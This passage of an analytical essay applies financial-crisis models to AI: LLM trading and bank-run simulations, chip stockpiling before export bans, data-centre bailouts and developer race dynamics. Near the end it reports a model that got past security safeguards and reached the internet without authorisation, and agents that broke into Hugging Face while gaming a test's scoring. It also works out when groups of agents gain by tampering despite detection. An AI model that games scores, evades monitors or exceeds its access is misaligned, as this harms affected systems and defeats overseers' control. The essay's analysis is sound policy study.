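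Suppose the asset is worth either $100 or nothing, signals are right 70% of the time, and three people have just bought. A trader with a bad signal can still work out that the asset is worth about $83 on average. The market maker's price is about $58, so the trader should buy. A firm will usually tell its trading system to make money, so this version may be closer to real use than the one in which the models mostly followed their own signals.

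Hansen and Lee's experiment provides little evidence about Danielsson and Uthemann's model because it tests a different reason for copying others. Its traders could learn from earlier trades, but later trades did not affect the payoff from their own choices. In a run, an investor who stays loses money because others leave, even if she learns nothing new from seeing them go.

Experiments on price bubbles also disagree. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models kept prices close to an asset's value in a market where people typically produce bubbles and crashes, and that the models held more similar portfolios than people do. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) instead found human-like behaviour in a market of only AI traders, and suggests that regulators could stabilise such markets by requiring certain instructions in the systems' prompts. Other instructions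 could presumably create bubbles, so we can't predict from either result how a trading firm's own system would behave.

### Bank runs among language models

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank run. Fifteen depositors, all using the same language model, decided in each of twelve rounds whether to leave their money in a bank. The bank could survive if enough of them stayed, but it had to sell assets at a discount once withdrawals used up its cash. Across seven models with five trials each, the bank failed in 77% of trials, including every trial with four of the models.

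Part of this failure rate may come from the design. The models reported a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation then drew the action at random with that probability. A depositor who reports a 5% chance in every round has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point over twelve rounds. A cautious answer that would never have led a person to withdraw could therefore help bring down the bank. Fu and colleagues also set the bank's finances to make failure possible, so 77% is not an estimate of how often real banks would fail.

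Comparing the remedies is more informative, because every version used the same procedure. Failures fell to 26% when depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before leaving and could see how much money the others had committed. Coalitions worked better than letting the bank pay depositors to stay. In a similar game about lenders renewing a company's loans, agreements that the borrower proposed without payment worked best. In the successful arrangements, many participants committed early, before withdrawals began to cause more withdrawals. This suggests an alternative to central bank lending, although the arrangements relied on the simulation to enforce every promise.

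AI traders might also learn to coordinate through experience. Dou, Goldstein and Ji have studied how trading programs can learn to collude by trial and error in simulated markets. Danielsson and Uthemann cite similar work on pricing programs, and expect AI systems to train one another by reacting to one another's trades. Collusion could make an automatic facility easier to exploit. The funds in the earlier example have to share the £50 million cost of opening it, and without collusion each would prefer to let the others pay.

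It is less clear that programs could learn to run together by trial and error. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, note that a typical rich country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, which leaves AI systems with very little to learn from. Programs could practise on small daily shocks, but a strategy that works on those may fail in a crisis. Language models do not need this practice, because they can reason about a run from what they have read about earlier ones.

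### What is known about real markets

None of these experiments put real money at risk. The closest real case is the American flash crash of 2010, in which simple high-speed trading programs made a sudden fall worse by withdrawing from the market together. Those programs followed narrow rules in one market, so the crash is evidence of how quickly automated trading can worsen a fall, but not of how systems that reason about the authorities' next move would behave.

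*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) cites a finding that hedge funds using generative AI earn abnormal returns 2–4% a year higher than those that do not. The difference may exist only because better-run funds adopted AI sooner, and higher returns are not enough to predict how a fund would trade in a panic.

Danielsson and Uthemann predict that AI will absorb small shocks and amplify large ones. Years of low volatility would therefore fit both their theory and the view that AI is harmless. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to check whether AI-run firms that buy during small falls switch to selling during larger ones.

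Authorities know little about who uses AI and for what. Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) quotes a Financial Stability Board warning that consistent data on AI use are scarce, especially for firms outside the main regulations. In December 2025 Danielsson judged that people still made most final decisions in finance but were gradually letting AI act under supervision. By August 2026 he was describing bank treasuries, which manage a bank's cash, as among the largest users of AI in banking, but he gave no figures. The share m in the run model is therefore unknown for bank treasuries, where it matters most.

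Human approval would slow a run, but it would not make the traders more diverse. If fifty treasurers receive the same advice to withdraw and each approves it within ten minutes, the run is delayed by at most ten minutes. Danielsson and Uthemann propose a register in which firms list the AI systems they use for critical functions. Li and Bandyopadhyay's results suggest that the register should also record which system each order came from, because a list of installed systems would not show whether one of them accounted for most of the selling.

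## Emergency measures for AI shocks that people and AI systems will anticipate

An AI shock is a sudden, large harm or disruption from AI systems or their use, such as a wave of cyberattacks or the failure of companies that borrowed too much to build data centres. Governments can respond by restricting chip supply, supporting failing companies or ordering developers to slow down. Chip buyers, lenders and developers have reason to plan for these measures, and some had begun to by the end of 2026.

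### Chip orders ahead of an export ban

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. After a round of restrictions in October 2023, the American chip maker Nvidia launched the H20, a less powerful chip that it could still legally sell there.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in 2024 in case Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip too, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. They asked Nvidia to deliver about a million chips, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. One source valued these rush orders at more than $12 billion. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* put Chinese companies' H20 orders in the first three months of 2025 at $16 billion or more. In early April the Trump administration announced that exporters would need a licence for the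 H20. Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth of the rush orders before the rule took effect.

If $12 billion buys a year's supply, each $1 billion that arrived in time postponed the effect of the rule by about a month.

Buying early is a bet much like selling a weak currency, because the buyer accepts a small, known cost to avoid a large one. Suppose that buying six months early costs 10% of the price, in interest and in lost value as better chips appear, and that a substitute would cost 50% more after a ban. Buying early pays if the probability of a ban within those six months, p, satisfies

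p × 50% > 10%,

which means any probability above 20%. The buyers resemble the traders in Krugman's model who take the central bank's last dollars at the old price.

Early orders may also encourage other customers to order early, because a customer who waits joins a longer queue and a growing stockpile gives officials a reason to act sooner. Both points are inferences from the currency models, and none of the reports links the date of the licence rule to the orders.

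The companies may have needed more chips. The Standard's *Chinese firms place US16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* cites a Reuters report from February that attributed the surge in orders to booming demand for the cheap AI models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Without a ban, orders later in the year would have fallen if the companies had been stockpiling and continued if their demand was growing. The licence rule made that comparison impossible. Preparations that began in 2024 and a request for a year's supply within months fit stockpiling better, although the evidence comes from unnamed sources.

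Nvidia also had to bet on the date of the ban. As OODAloop explains, Nvidia would earn the revenue if it delivered the chips in time, but would waste the effort if the ban came first. The rush orders work out at about $12,000 per chip. If each chip cost half that to make and nobody outside China wanted it, Nvidia should have gone ahead only if it thought delivery was more likely than not. A supplier's fear of a ban can therefore slow a rush started by customers who fear the same ban.

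A rule that takes effect as soon as officials announce it leaves no time for last-minute orders, and the licence rule did cut deliveries short. But buyers who have learned from earlier rounds to expect another can still stock up before the announcement. A monthly quota on legal sales might work better, because it would limit how much anybody could buy early, whatever they expected.

### A government guarantee for data centres

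On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the US government should backstop the company's investment in AI infrastructure. KION reported that she said a guarantee could "really drop the cost of the financing" and increase the loan-to-value, the share of an asset's price that a company can borrow.

Her remark describes both effects that an expected rescue had on the government bond in the earlier example. Suppose lenders will finance 60% of a data centre without a guarantee and 85% with one. A company with $4 billion of its own money can build $10 billion worth of data centres without the guarantee and $26.7 billion worth with it. If the data centres later lose half their value, lenders without a guarantee lose $1 billion. With the guarantee, the company owes $22.7 billion against assets worth $13.3 billion, and the public pays the $9.3 billion shortfall.

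Friar withdrew the remark the same night. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* quotes her saying that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" and that OpenAI was not seeking one. The White House's AI czar soon ruled out a bailout, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?*. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports that unnamed officials said on 7 November that the idea was not on the table.

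Refusing was easy at that point, because OpenAI was not asking to be saved from collapse. Lenders who remember Fannie Mae may expect a rescue once banks and pension funds hold the debt. That expectation creates moral hazard only if it leads them to lend more or charge lower interest, and the episode doesn't show that it did. Researchers could check whether interest rates on AI companies' bonds fell after Friar's remark and rose after the denials. But she withdrew the remark within hours, so finding no reaction would prove little.

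A government could make its refusal to rescue investors more believable by preparing to keep essential services running when a company fails. If hospitals depended on a failed company's models, the government could pay to run the data centres while shareholders and lenders took their losses. This is an inference from the rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose bondholders lost nothing partly because a default would have hurt so many others.

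### Developers that slow down only if their rivals do

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic says it hoped that other companies and governments would require safeguards at the same thresholds.

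On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with one that omitted the promise. It attributed the change to a "collective action problem". It argued that the overall risk depends on all developers, and that if careful companies paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

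This sounds like a depositor who will stay in a bank only if the others stay. Whether it is the same problem depends on what a developer gains by racing alone. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model of a two-player race from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. The outcome depends on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. The invented payoffs below illustrate three of the model's four outcomes:

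| | Both slow down | Race while the rival slows down | Slow down while the rival races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 | Slow down, whatever the rival does |
| Trust | 10 | 9 | 2 | 4 | Do what the rival does |
| Preemption | 10 | 12 | 2 | 4 | Race, whatever the rival does |

In the remaining outcome, Subversion, the leader slows down and the laggard sprints to catch up.

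Only Trust resembles a run. In Trust, a developer that slows down gains 1 if its rival also slows down and loses 2 if its rival races, so it should slow down only if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to slow down. Slowing down is harder to justify with more rivals. If a single racer can spoil the arrangement, and each of five rivals has an independent 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that they all will is only 59%.

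In Preemption, reassurance achieves nothing, because racing yields more even when the rival is certain to slow down. A penalty of 4 for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did, because racing would then yield 8 if the rival slowed down and 0 if the rival raced.

Anthropic's explanation of its February policy change fits Trust, but a company that meant to race anyway would have reason to give the same explanation. The change may also have made later promises harder to believe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes it as abandoning earlier commitments and calls it a matter of trust.

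### What developers did after September 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps for coordination in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this commitment, while Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

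President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported. It may make companies more confident that their rivals will be careful, which helps in Trust, but it doesn't impose the penalty that Preemption requires.

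Both leading companies also slowed some of their work without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its most capable models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. On 30 November Anthropic said it would start the main training of its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports both decisions and OpenAI's statement that the pause hurt its competitive position. A developer's best choice therefore depends on its own risk of accidents and theft as well as on its rivals.

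But these delays were short, and both companies wanted rules that would bind others. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared safety standards, which would keep companies that spend longer on safety from falling behind.

Outsiders also have to take the length of Anthropic's delay on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training start. Anthropic's share-offering document of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk, so the company probably did delay something. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader gains more than its rivals from a rule that preserves everyone's position, though its concern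 may still be sincere.

Amodei argues that a developer can make caution worthwhile even if its rivals race. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then take more interest in that practice. In the table, this would raise the payoff from slowing down alone. If that payoff rose from 2 to 5, Trust would become Safe Harmony. Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of its value in recruiting.

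### Checking a slowdown, and planning around it

Embedded evaluators could help companies in Trust because much of the evidence of a slowdown is inside the developer's own systems. The New Indian Express piece compares the problem with the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests, which left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. A data centre training a more powerful model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

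Anthropic will also test a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days after a large advance, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study each model and to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.

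Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls a 14-day wait inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models remain before a critical level of capability, so a 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because companies would continue other research while they waited.

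Developers who expect such a law could plan around it. They could divide a large advance into several that are each too small to trigger the wait, or describe capabilities research as safety research, which Anthropic's own 14-day rule exempts. They could also finish a training run before the law takes effect, much as the chip buyers hurried their orders. These are inferences from how firms treat financial rules, since no developer has yet faced such a law.

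China complicates the plan further. Amodei wants the United States to slow down while restricting China's access to chips, but a long public debate about new restrictions would give Chinese companies another reason to order chips early. In the KU Leuven model, a laggard stops sprinting when it sees a catastrophe as worse than it did before, not when it has fewer chips. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that believes this will put a high value on winning, which makes Preemption more likely.

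A race also differs from a bank run because winning does not remove the danger. A depositor who withdraws in time has her money, whatever happens to the bank, but a developer that wins the race is still exposed to any AI system that nobody can control, including one it built. Evidence of that danger could therefore persuade developers to slow down, whereas evidence that a bank is weak makes depositors withdraw faster.

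### AI agents that pursue a score

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) suggests that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them. If so, the damage was a by-product, like the damage from a currency speculator's trade. An agent that pursues only a score would leave a target alone if attacking it lowered the score, so it belongs with speculators, between passive hazards and adversaries. This classification depends on inferring the agents' motive from their behaviour, like the guesses about why Russia sold its American bonds, and other goals could have led to the same attack.

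A penalty may still fail if it applies to one agent at a time. Amodei writes that the agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Suppose honest work earns a score of 60, undetected tampering earns 100 and detected tampering earns nothing. The developer detects 90% of attempts. An agent working alone would expect only 10 from tampering, so it does better by working honestly. But if ten agents each try once, and a single undetected attempt earns the whole group 100, the group's chance of success is

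1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

Its expected score is now 65, so tampering is worthwhile. If one detected attempt cancelled the whole group's score, tampering would no longer be worthwhile, because a single attempt would bring an expected score of 10 and further attempts would lower it.

This calculation assumes that agents weigh scores as a trader weighs profits. But agents learn from the scores they receive in training, so a penalty the developer announces but rarely applies might not affect them. Stricter detection could also produce agents that are better at evading detection, much as a leverage rule leads firms to look for borrowing that the rule does not count.

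The July attack did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He does not present this as a calculation.

### How far the financial comparison holds

Financial authorities can often deter speculators because speculators have limited capital and fear losses. They can look for warnings in market prices, central banks can create money, and payments can make good many of the losses. The entries below are judgements about how far each of these conditions holds for AI:

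| | Chip buyers | Lenders to AI companies | Rival developers | Score-seeking agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capital? | Yes, unless a state pays | Yes | Yes | Limited computing power, but expendable copies |
| Fear of losses? | Yes | Yes, unless they expect a rescue | Yes, but also of falling behind | Only of a lower score |
| Useful prices? | Few | Bond and share prices | Share prices, which say little about safety | None |
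| Can an authority create what it needs? | No | Yes, money | No | No |
| Can it reverse the harm? | It cannot easily recall delivered chips | Mostly | Not if thieves copy a dangerous model | Partly, but stolen data stays stolen |

The comparison works best for lenders to AI companies, since their problem is financial. It is weaker for rival developers, partly because share prices are a poor measure of risk to the public. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning its delay became news, according to Tech Trenches. The index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares, so we can't infer from the rise what investors thought of the delay.

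Fear of losses also deters a company less when the harm could exceed everything it owns. If an AI system did $500 billion of damage and its developer could pay only $100 billion, the developer would bear a fifth of the loss and might take risks that the public would not accept. Amodei wants to regulate companies as well as keep them liable for harm, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone isn't enough.

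No authority can create trained repair crews or clean computers the way the European Central Bank can create euros. If a country can restore 100 hospital networks a week and an attack disables 500, the last hospitals wait five weeks. This emergency capacity resembles the reserves behind a currency peg, because others can calculate when it will run out.

Remedies that change payoffs fail when somebody wants the harm itself. A government that wants chips for a war will pay more for them, and one that believes AI will decide its survival may accept any penalty for racing. A person can also give AI agents the goal of causing damage, and changing how the developer scores those agents would not help if that person controls a copy. A government facing such opponents has to limit the damage directly by spreading protection across its weakest sites (as in the earlier comparison of sabotage with chance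 hazards) and keeping backups that an attacker cannot reach.

Publishing emergency capacity can have opposite effects on different attackers. An extortionist who knows that hospitals can recover within a week can demand less money from them and may not bother to attack. A saboteur who reads the published capacity learns that hitting 500 hospitals would do much more harm than hitting 100.
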